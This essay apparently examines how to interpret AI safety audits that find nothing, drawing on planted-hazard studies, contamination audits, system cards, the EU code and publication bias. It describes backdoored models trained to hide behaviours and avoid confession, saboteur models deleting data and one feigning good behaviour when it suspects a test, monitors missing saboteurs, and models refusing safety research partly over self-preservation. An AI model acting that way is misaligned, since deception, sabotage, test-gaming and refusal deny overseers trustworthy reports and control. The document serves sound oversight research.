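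In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat the test thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising work only when the user is a researcher at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method on half of each group.

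The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
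| Many generated prompts that include the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

How a model acquired its behaviour mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2 per cent on models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

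Success also varied greatly between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs on one of the models sceptical of AI regulation. An average detection probability can therefore hide hazards that the searchers would almost never find.

These success rates are not quite detection probabilities, because the agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour. It had to guess what the behaviour was, so it could never report finding nothing. This study had no clean models either.

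The third test was closer to a real release decision. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. Petri tested the models with about 700 different starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts, apparently for each model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

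On its own, the automated auditor Petri identified only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained on examples from a model told to do as much damage as possible. Petri had flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but its overall reports left them out, and the two models' average scores looked like those of the benign models. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A sponsor who saw only the summaries would have received two false null results, even though Petri had already recorded the sabotage.

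### What three out of three shows

Finding three saboteurs out of three does not show that the detection probability is 100 per cent. If the auditor has a chance *d* of finding each saboteur, independently of the others, the chance of finding all three is *d*³. This equals 5 per cent when *d* is about 0.37, so the 95 per cent lower bound on the detection probability is about 37 per cent. Suppose the developer in the earlier example uses this figure, and its auditor never raises false alarms. A null result then lowers its estimate from 10 per cent to

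0.1 × 0.63 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 6.6 per cent,

which is still above its limit of 5 per cent for release.

The lower bound is pessimistic. If the developer initially treated every detection probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, it should estimate that probability at 80 per cent after the searchers found all three planted hazards. A null result would then lower its estimate of the chance of a real hazard to 2.2 per cent, and it would release the model. Planting more hazards would reduce the disagreement between the two methods.

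| Planted hazards found | Lower bound on detection probability | Estimate after a null result, using the bound | Estimate after a null result, using the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 14 of 14 | 81% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

The false alarm rate is even less certain. By the same reasoning, a rate as high as 78 per cent is compatible with no false alarms on two benign models. If the detection probability is 37 per cent and the auditor wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models, a null result lowers the estimate only to 8.1 per cent. Bowman was probably not guessing, since an auditor who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right only once in 32 times, but five models are too few to measure either rate closely.

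The three finds may also be weaker evidence than three independent trials, because the saboteurs were all versions of one model and the same person judged them in one sitting. If he had a bad day or used the wrong method, he might have missed all three. The 16 runs that Sheshadri and colleagues made on each model have a similar limit. They show fairly well how often the agent finds that model's hazard, but repeating them doesn't extend the test beyond 14 kinds of hazard.

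### Hazards that somebody thought of

Somebody has to think of a hazard before they can plant it, so critics can object that planted hazards give no information about the catch-all (the hazards nobody has listed).

One reply is that only the searchers' own list matters. If the planters keep the hazard secret, it is unlisted as far as the searchers know. Anthropic's four teams, for instance, had no reason at the start to suspect an aim involving errors in reward models. Their success is some evidence that people can find a hazard they did not have in mind.

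This reply fails when planters and searchers have similar ideas about what might go wrong. In the saboteur audit, Petri already scored each model for "Unprompted Sabotage of Anthropic", so the exercise was close to a test for a named hazard. *AuditBench* suggests that looking for the wrong hazards can hinder a search. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, but most of the 14 planted behaviours had nothing to do with sabotage, and the agent did slightly worse with Petri's results than without them. When it read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs its questions followed up ideas from Petri's results, such as a wish to avoid being shut down.

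*AuditBench* also had an unintended fault. A mistake in some of its training data taught many of the models to continue past their own answer and write the user's next message. The researchers discovered this when they scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. It was the only such behaviour they could reproduce, and it appeared in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The scan shows that an open-ended check can find an unforeseen fault, but a fault that appears in a fifth of transcripts is much easier to notice than most of the hazards that worry developers.

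A developer can make the exercise harder by asking outsiders to choose the hazards. It can also plant hazards that surprised other people, such as the coordination between agents in the Hugging Face attack.

### Faults that are easier to find than natural ones

The way developers plant hazards may also make them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow extra training changes a small part of a model's internal activity, which auditors can often interpret. A hazard that develops gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Anthropic similarly notes that, unlike in its own game, auditors of a real model cannot expect a small set of documents to explain everything wrong with it.

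The saboteurs were also easy to detect for other reasons. Although the researchers had meant them to sabotage only Anthropic's work, they also sabotaged some unrelated coding tasks, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. He could also learn their intentions by writing the first words of their answers or by reading their private reasoning, though Treutlein and colleagues say these methods might not work on a saboteur that arose differently.

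He would probably have succeeded without these statements, because he also found acts of sabotage by all three models. The game also made his job harder, because its benign models behaved more erratically than the models Anthropic releases. If he had compared the three saboteurs with a released model, the scores alone would have been enough to identify them.

But all three sometimes sabotaged their work openly. A model might instead do slightly worse work than it could, in ways that look like honest mistakes. No single transcript would be strong evidence of sabotage, so auditors would have to compare the model's average performance with what it should achieve. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

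Developers can respond by planting hazards in several ways and comparing the results. If the success rates in *AuditBench* were detection probabilities, a null result from the best tool on the easiest group of models (86.6 per cent) would lower a 10 per cent prior to 1.5 per cent. At the average rate on the hardest group (22.2 per cent), a null result would lower it only to 8.0 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which training method best imitates the hazards of future models, so a cautious developer should use the lower rate, or at least check whether using it would change its decision.

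### Models that recognise a test

All these detection rates hold only if a model behaves the same way in the test as it would in use. A model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave well only during the test.

One of the saboteurs showed how this could work. In a test, a supposed employee pressed it to release another AI model without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur stated its goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was a trap. It reasoned that if it was, refusing might earn trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, which looked like good behaviour, and only its private reasoning revealed the motive.

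More searching does not solve this problem. Suppose half of all models with a hazard would recognise any test and behave well in it. The detection probability then cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many prompts the testers send. With a prior of 10 per cent, even an otherwise perfect search would leave the probability of a hazard at 5.3 per cent, so no null result could justify the release. The rule of three also fails, because its linking assumption no longer holds.

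None of the three studies measured how much evaluation awareness lowers the detection rate. Treutlein and colleagues leave this to future research and suggest training saboteurs that notice synthetic tests. If auditors missed a planted saboteur of this kind, they would know that their null results could not rule out similar hazards.

Auditors could also examine a model's internal activity, where a hidden aim might show even when the model behaves well. The fastest team in Anthropic's game did this with software that breaks the activity down into recognisable concepts. The researchers later found that simply searching the training data for related text would have worked equally well in that case. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or alter internal activity helped with some of the easier models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average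 with these tools than with chat alone.

### Searchers who rarely find anything

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues first demonstrated it in visual searches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their observers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the trials contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If a developer's testers had these miss rates, a null result would lower a 10 per cent prior probability of a hazard to 0.8 per cent at the lower miss rate and 3.2 per cent at the higher one.

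Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation, which is that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target and they give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports eye-tracking evidence for giving up sooner, as people look at fewer objects when targets become rarer. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability in searching*, uses Bayes' theorem to explain why a low prior can shorten a search. Someone who starts out almost sure that there is nothing to find needs to search only a little to feel certain.

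Exercises with planted hazards may overstate detection rates in routine work. Three of the five models in the saboteur audit had a hazard, as did every model in the other two studies. An auditor who has just reviewed 20 harmless models may read less carefully than one who knows that a saboteur is probably among the next five. The difference matters because two of the three saboteurs were found only through a person's reading.

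The effect could be weaker for AI testers, because it depends partly on feedback, and testers who report finding nothing seldom find out whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues cite a study of road hazards in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback.

Many airports use Threat Image Projection systems, which add pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. The screener then learns that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack and measures their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

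Becker and colleagues tested whether inserted targets reduce misses. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 trials, a tenth of which had a T. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, at least half of them containing a T, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mostly at finding the kind the researchers had inserted more often. Eye tracking suggested that the insertions drew people's attention to features of that target but did not make them inspect more items.

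If the sponsor of an open-ended search keeps planting the same few hazards, its testers may become better at finding those and no better at finding anything else. The sponsor should therefore vary the planted hazards widely.

Other studies are less encouraging about inserted targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets and found that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Even if planted hazards do not make AI testers more alert, a sponsor can measure the testers' detection rate under working conditions by slipping hazards into ordinary assignments and perhaps paying testers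 who find them.

### An audit that reports its own detection rate

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) published detection rates together with their null results. They tested whether AI models score higher on public tests because they saw the questions in training, a problem called contamination. They took 200 questions from each of two tests, one in mathematics and one in science, and wrote two new versions of each question with the same answer. A model that had memorised the public wording should do better on it than on the new versions. Under a rule fixed in advance, none of the five open models they audited showed such an advantage.

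They then calculated what the audit could have detected by adding an artificial advantage to their data and repeating the analysis thousands of times. A simple comparison of scores detected an advantage of ten percentage points at least 95 per cent of the time. But their rule for claiming contamination was stricter, because a new version of a question can be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. That rule detected the same advantage in only 5 per cent of the mathematics audits and 11 per cent of the science audits, and raised a false alarm in at most 0.4 per cent.

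Readers can use these figures to calculate how little evidence the null results provide. If a reader initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a model had a ten-point advantage, a null result under the strict rule would lower this to about 9.6 per cent for mathematics and 9.0 per cent for science. Without the detection rates, a reader might have taken "no advantage found" in five models as good evidence that none was contaminated.

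The calculation assumed that contamination raises scores only on the public wording. To check this, Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 of the mathematics questions. Relative to questions the models had not seen, scores rose by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on new wording. The audit compares the two wordings, so it could detect only the difference of about 6 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that it missed about 76 per cent of the effect, with a range from 50 to 113 per cent. In one model, scores rose more on the new wording than on the old, so the audit's measure had the wrong sign.

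The four models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the leak was deliberate and concentrated, so the share could differ in larger models. Still, the experiment exposed a weakness that the first calculation could not, because it planted contamination in the models and then audited them, while the calculation only added the expected sign of contamination to the results. A developer that tests its grading software on invented harmful answers is doing the same kind of check as the calculation, and could miss a hazard that produces answers of an unexpected form.

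Planting can also fail unnoticed. In their first attempt with the science test, Opoku and Banahene trained a model on questions followed by the letter of the right answer. But their scoring method compared how likely the model found the text of each option and ignored the letters. Training appeared to go well, but scores on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. A check they had planned beforehand showed they had planted no contamination, so they drew no conclusion about the audit. They then trained the model on the text of the answers, which raised its score on the leaked wording by 49 points relative to other questions. The audit measured an advantage of minus 2 points and missed the leak because the new versions of the science questions kept the original answer options.

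## Writing the report of a search that found nothing

Opoku and Banahene published the detection rate of their contamination audit, so readers could see that its null results were weak. Most AI safety reports don't give readers enough information to make this check. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one measure of harm for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

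### What a reader needs to know

Testers should begin their report by describing the system they examined: its version, system prompt, tools and active safeguards. If they tested a pre-release snapshot, the developer should add a list of later changes. Readers also need to know what the testers could see, such as the model's private reasoning.

The report should then cover who searched, who paid them and how many hours they spent on each area. A single total would hide a thinly searched area, such as area C in the earlier example.

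Testers will find it harder to list the areas they left out, since they can name only the gaps they have noticed. They can partly solve this by describing the conditions that all their trials shared, such as one agent at a time, English only and no task longer than an hour. Suppose a team had published such a description in June 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, any reader could have seen that the team's null result gave no reassurance about agents that coordinate, even if nobody on the team had thought of coordination.

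Testers also have to explain what would have counted as a find, who decided, and which leads they dropped and why. If they dropped 30 leads, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a real hazard, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one was real. In OpenAI's sycophancy episode, the remark that the model felt slightly off would have belonged on the list of dropped leads.

Finally, readers need the measured detection probability and false alarm rate, the claim the testers think their results support, and the date or system change after which that claim no longer applies.

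### Adapting Kaur's template

Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields for reporting a null result from red teaming. The developer fills in one form for each model and each category of harm, so somebody must already have named the harm.

The fields that describe the work need no changes for an open-ended search. They include the method, what counts as one trial, the number of trials, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation between related trials, and how closely the prompts resemble real use.

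The evidentiary threshold, which is the highest likelihood ratio at which a null result justifies a release, also carries over. Kaur derives it from the prior odds and the losses from the two possible mistakes. In the developer's example, releasing a hazardous model loses 95 more than taking the precaution, and an unnecessary precaution loses 5, so the first mistake is 19 times as bad. The prior odds of a hazard are 1 to 9. The threshold is therefore 1/(19 × 1/9), or about 0.47, and the search's ratio of 0.2 is below it.

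For an open-ended search, the prior odds must include the catch-all for unlisted hazards. The staff gave it 3 percentage points, which lowers the threshold to 0.35. If the testers had no chance of finding an unlisted hazard, their null result would have a ratio of 0.38, slightly too high to meet the threshold.

Other fields need substitutes. Testers can replace the harm category with their rule for what counts as a find. They can replace Kaur's success rates against unsafe models and against acceptable models with the detection and false alarm rates from an exercise with planted hazards.

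A report on an open-ended search has to leave a few fields of Kaur's form blank. These cover how consistently the model behaves when testers reword a harmful request, and whether the harm may be too rare for any practical test to rule out. Nobody can fill them in for a harm they have not thought of. The form also has no fields for dropped leads, areas left out or an expiry date, so the report has to add them.

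### What different wordings claim

Testers can describe the same null result in several ways, and each description supports different conclusions. In the table, X stands for a kind of harmful answer, and the figures are invented.

| Wording | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| "There is no evidence of X" | Nothing, unless the reader also knows that somebody looked |
| "We found no instances of X" | Somebody looked, and did not classify anything they saw as X |
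| "We found no instances of X in 2,000 independent trials" | In similar use, the rate of X that these testers would recognise is probably below 0.15% |
| "We exclude rates of X above 0.25%, at 95% confidence" | In similar use, the rate of X is probably below 0.25%, including cases the testers would not recognise |

The limit in the last row is higher because it allows for missed cases. If the testers' grading software recognises 60 per cent of harmful answers, 2,000 trials count as only 1,200, and three divided by 1,200 is 0.25 per cent. The sentence in that row is a weaker claim about the rate than the one above it, but it is about X itself. As with the rule of three, neither limit means there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below it.

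Kaur recommends that a laboratory testing for a rare harm publish the upper limit instead of reporting that it observed no harmful outputs. In an open-ended search, the target is any hazard, and nobody knows what share of all hazards the testers would recognise. They can still state a limit for hazards that resemble the planted ones, as long as they include that condition in the same sentence.

### Exclusion limits in particle physics

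Particle physicists often look for a particle and fail to find it. They then report an exclusion limit, which marks the possibilities their data rule out, alongside the limit they expected to reach if the particle did not exist.

In 2003, physicists who had searched for the Higgs boson at CERN's LEP collider excluded masses below 114.4 GeV (a unit of particle mass) at 95 per cent confidence. They had expected to exclude masses up to 115.3 GeV. Nine years later, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the particle at about 125 GeV. The null result was correct for the range it covered, and readers could tell from the limit that heavier masses were still possible.

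The expected limit helps readers separate a sensitive search from a lucky one. Suppose known processes should produce four events that look like the signal. If physicists record exactly four, the usual method at the Large Hadron Collider excludes any signal that would add more than about 5.9 events on average. If they record none, the limit drops to 3.0, although their equipment is no better. A reader who sees the expected limit of 5.9 next to the 3.0 can tell that the lower limit came from luck. For AI testers, a detection probability measured on planted hazards helps in a similar way, because it does not depend on the result of the real search.

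Some physics searches have no named target. Physicists working on ATLAS, one of the collider's large detectors, sorted collisions recorded in 2015 into more than 700 classes according to the particles produced. Their software then compared more than 100,000 regions of the data with simulations of known physics. With so many comparisons, chance alone will produce some large mismatches. The team therefore planned to treat any significant mismatch as a named target and test it on new data, but found no significant mismatches. To learn what the search could have detected, the team used a test similar to planting a hazard. They removed known rare processes from the simulation and checked whether the software flagged the resulting mismatches.

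Physicists can also state a limit without naming a particle. If they expected four events in a region and recorded four, they can exclude any new process that would have added more than about 5.9 events there. A theorist who proposes a new particle ten years later can calculate how many events it would have added and check whether the old data rule it out.

AI testers could make their null results useful in the same way by keeping the transcripts, so that anyone who thinks of a new hazard can look for it in old tests. But they cannot copy the method fully, because physicists have a theory that predicts what the data should look like if there is nothing new, and nobody has such a theory for the ordinary behaviour of a language model, so a person or a grading model still has to decide which oddities matter.

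### A government institute's null result

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a null result. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5. This was a directed search for a named hazard, but the report has most of the fields that a report of an open-ended search needs.

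The researchers built on Petri, the automated auditor. One model played the user and supplied the tool results, while the tested model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the work would change the tested model, and whether it worked alone or with a user. Each task gave the tested model a chance to do worse work than it was capable of.

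Software flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. The researchers read a subset of these and judged all of them to be false alarms, mostly cases in which a model gave reasonable grounds for a poor choice, though they cannot completely rule out sabotage in these cases. In their summary, they write that they found "no instances", but in the caption to their results they write that they did not find "clear" attempts. The second wording fits the evidence better, because they did not read every flagged conversation and some of their judgements were uncertain.

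They list four limits:

- A model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, or after some trigger that they did not try.
- They tested a limited set of scenarios.
- The models could often tell the sabotage scenarios from real work when asked to.
- They did not test other ways in which a misaligned model could cause harm.

They also measured part of the third problem. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could pick out the simulated conversation only 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. But the sabotage scenarios involved higher stakes than ordinary work, and the models used this to recognise them. The Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without a reasoning step and 17.1 per cent with one. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weaker evidence, and readers can tell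 this only because the researchers reported that they could not read that model's reasoning.

The main thing missing is the detection probability. Souly and colleagues say they found it hard to tune the grading software because they had no confirmed case of sabotage. Planted saboteurs could have supplied such cases. When Treutlein and colleagues made three saboteurs, Petri's overall reports identified only one. That rate can't be applied to AISI's search, which used a different set-up and grader, but it is a reason to measure the rate for that search too.

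Refusals also affect how many trials to count. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often declined to help with the research, sometimes because they objected to making a model less inclined to preserve itself. A model that refuses openly has not had the chance to sabotage the task in secret. If half the trials ended in refusal, the upper limit on the sabotage rate among accepted tasks would double. The auditor could also go back and try a different approach after a refusal, so one scenario could produce several conversations. The researchers therefore reported some results separately for the last conversation, for any conversation and for the average across all of them.

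The researchers were looking for sabotage, so the refusals were an unexpected finding. They also saw a refusal outside the test, when Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text for the study. A report of a directed search should include unexpected findings like these, since some readers may care more about them than about the original question.

A shorter public account, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, also reports no instances and gives some of the limits. It leaves out the flagged conversations and GPT-5, so readers who want to weigh the null result need the longer version.

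### Two system cards from 2026

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties" in its summary. Anthropic compares the model with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that it had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

"New" makes this a claim about differences between the models, so it would still be true if Fable 5 had a hazard that Anthropic missed, as long as Opus 5 had it too. "Concerning" means somebody judged which properties mattered, so a reader also needs to know what the testers noticed and decided not to worry about.

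Anthropic's main broad search is partly open-ended. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outsider's summary of how the company audited an earlier model, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model could simulate users and tools and restart conversations, and a second model scored the results on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. The investigator could therefore explore freely, but the scores covered only those kinds of behaviour, so any other hazard would count as a find only if someone noticed it in another way.

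The number of independent trials is also unclear. If all 2,300 sessions were independent and none showed a given behaviour, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.13 per cent. If the two sessions on each scenario always gave the same result, the limit would be 0.26 per cent.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier tests, which are now named hazards, and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. The robustness claim is also comparative, so OpenAI could make it whether the share of successful attacks fell from 10 per cent to 5 per cent or from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, although the residual risk would be 100 times higher in the first case.

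OpenAI also describes fixing problems that its testers found. A search that leads to a fix does not produce a null result for the fixed model. A null result for that model requires testers to search again after the last fix, and readers need to know how much of the searching took place after it.

### What the EU code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what companies with the most advanced models should do under the EU's voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety chapter.

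Signatories to the code commit to open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This testing is part of analysing risks that a signatory has already identified, and its stated purpose is to understand each of those risks better. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others among broad types such as risks to public health. On this wording, a signatory could do its open-ended testing only within familiar categories and still comply.

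Before a release, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. Several of its required contents match what a reader of a null result needs:

- the versions of the model and how they differ
- how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, with all the results that bear on the risks
- the access and other resources that internal and external testers had
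- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the foreseeable conditions under which the case for the model's safety would no longer hold.

The last of these works as an expiry clause. Developers must also update the report when something seriously undermines that case, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The code suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

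Five sample transcripts give the AI Office an idea of what a test looked like, but they are a poor check for missed hazards. If a behaviour appears in 1 per cent of transcripts, a random sample of five has a 4.9 per cent chance of including it. The AI Office can ask for more transcripts.

The code does not explicitly call for a detection probability or a list of areas left out. The closest it comes is listing statistical power as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release, but this does not clearly oblige them to keep the transcripts, without which nobody could check old tests for a new hazard.

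The public may see much less. Developers publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

### Registering an exploratory search

Researchers often register a study by filing a dated plan before they see any results. Kaur wants AI developers to register the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria. Testers in an open-ended search cannot specify the first two in advance, but they can register the system version, the hours they will spend on each area, how they will sort behaviours, what will count as a find, how they will use planted hazards and what they will claim if they find nothing.

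Researchers with a plan like this can still investigate unexpected findings. They can record each departure from the plan with its date and reason, so that readers can tell planned work from improvised. If publishing the plan early would let the developer prepare for the tests, the researchers can file it with a regulator and publish it afterwards.

Registration also shows how many searches a sponsor commissioned. Suppose a developer pays for five independent searches, each with a 50 per cent chance of finding a hazard if there is one. If there is a hazard, at least one search will miss it 97 per cent of the time, so the developer will almost always have a clean result to publish. If the developer publishes one clean search and keeps the others private, the likelihood ratio of that report is 0.97, instead of the 0.5 it would be if only one search had been run. With a public register, readers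 would know that four searches were missing.

### Does a list of gaps help attackers?

A developer may object that a list of unsearched areas shows attackers where to start. The objection is partly right for hazards that involve deliberate misuse, since a criminal who learns that testers worked only in English may try Welsh first. But the criminal learns only that nobody tested Welsh, not that the model is weak there, and could easily try another language without the list.

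Other hazards can cause harm without an attacker. A list showing that nobody tested several agents on a shared server is of little use to a criminal, and it warns customers who are about to use the model that way. If the list enters the training data, though, a model disposed to evade detection might learn from it where auditors do not look. This is speculative, but it is a reason to keep the most specific details private.

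The EU code gives the AI Office a Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it, and gives the public a redacted summary. A developer could leave an unsearched area out of the summary because the gap is embarrassing. Testers can make this harder by publishing the number of areas withheld and the broad subject of each, and by releasing the details once somebody has searched those areas. When outside evaluators study a model already on the market, the code normally lets the developer hold back their findings for no more than 30 business days.

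### A model report

The following report is invented. It describes an open-ended search of one model by an outside team.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Release version 3.1, with its standard instructions and all safeguards on |
| Access and tools | Answers and private reasoning; web browser and file storage; no training data or weights |
| Searchers | Six outside testers, paid a fixed fee by the developer, for 20 working days |
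| Trials | 40 separate campaigns of 50 prompts each; the campaign is the trial unit |
| Areas tried | Help with crime (20 campaigns), harm to users in conversation (14), work without supervision (6) |
| Areas left out | Languages other than English; several agents on one server; tasks longer than eight hours; one further area, on cybersecurity, disclosed only to the regulator |
| What counted as a find | Any behaviour that two reviewers separately judged capable of causing serious harm |
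| Finds | None |
| Leads dropped | 17: nine harmless on a second reading, seven caused by faulty test tools, and one unexplained (the model deleted a log file once, but not in 200 repeats) |
| Novelty | 20 kinds of behaviour each appeared in only one campaign, so two more campaigns should show about one new kind |
| Detection check | The testers found 12 of 15 varied planted hazards and wrongly reported a hazard in one of ten clean models |
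| Claim | For hazards like the planted ones, in the areas tried, readers should cut their odds to about two ninths. The search supports no claim about the areas left out |
| Lapses | On 30 September, or earlier if the developer retrains the model, adds a tool or lets several agents share a server |

The two ninths comes from the detection check. The testers missed 20 per cent of the planted hazards and reported nothing in 90 per cent of the clean models, and 0.2/0.9 is about 0.22. A reader who thought such hazards 10 per cent likely should now lower that estimate to 2.4 per cent. But 15 planted hazards are too few to measure the detection rate precisely, and the 95 per cent lower bound on that rate is 56 per cent. If the true rate were that low, the reader's estimate would fall only to 5.2 per cent, so a developer with a limit of 5 per cent might plant more hazards before relying on the result.

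## Why null results go unpublished and how that distorts the record

In most fields, researchers publish discoveries more readily than null results, a pattern called publication bias. But AI developers have reasons to do the opposite, because a null result about their own model reassures customers and regulators. A reader who sees a result from either group needs to know what that group would have published if the search had turned out differently.

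### The file drawer

In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave the problem its usual name and pointed out that nobody can tell how many studies in a field researchers have carried out but never reported. In the extreme case, none of the effects that a field studies are real, but 5 per cent of the studies still look significant by chance. The journals publish those, and the other 95 per cent stay in file drawers.

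Rosenthal also offered a way to calculate how many hidden null results it would take to overturn a published finding. Each study gets a score *Z*, the distance of its result from zero in standard errors. To combine *k* studies, add their scores and divide by √*k*. A combined score above 1.645 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If *X* more studies with an average score of zero are sitting in drawers, the sum stays the same but the divisor grows to √(*k* + *X*). The combined score falls to 1.645 when

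*X* = (Σ*Z*)²/2.706 − *k*.

Five published studies with a score of 2 each would therefore stop being significant together if there were about 32 unpublished ones. The true number could be lower, because if there is no effect and journals published the studies with the highest scores, the unpublished scores average slightly less than zero.

This calculation suits studies that all measure the same effect. Red-team reports rarely do, so it is more useful for their readers to know how many searches took place.

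### Where null results drop out

Researchers rarely have a count of all the studies that were run, published or not, but Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found a group of studies that had one. A US programme called TESS runs survey experiments for social scientists on representative samples of Americans. TESS reviews each proposal first and requires a large enough sample, so poor design is an unlikely reason for a study to go unpublished. The team traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, emailing the researchers when it could find no paper.

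About 22 per cent of the experiments had null results, meaning that most or all of the researchers' hypotheses failed. Only 20 per cent of these were published, compared with about 60 per cent of those with strong results. Most of the loss happened before any editor was involved, because the researchers never wrote up 65 per cent of the null results. Roughly 57 per cent of the written-up null results were published, compared with 63 per cent of the written-up strong ones, and the team found no significant relationship between result and publication at that stage.

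Twenty-six researchers explained why they had dropped a null result. Fifteen believed that nobody would publish it, even if they found it interesting themselves, and nine had turned to other projects. The remaining two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit, so the record contains their positive results without the null results that should appear alongside them.

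The fifteen pessimists may have judged their colleagues correctly. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists short descriptions of invented studies. One described a trial of an $8,000 grant for students from low-income families. Half of the economists read that the grant had raised the graduation rate by 6.6 percentage points, and the other half read that it had raised the rate by 1.1 points. The standard error was 2.9 points in both versions, so the two estimates were equally precise.

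The economists estimated that a null result lowered a study's chance of publication by 14.1 percentage points, from about 57 per cent to 42. They also rated studies with null results as less important and of lower quality. The penalty was similar among journal editors and PhD students. In a second experiment, PhD students and junior researchers judged the null results to be much less precise, although they were shown the same standard errors. Some of the penalty therefore seems to be a simple statistical mistake.

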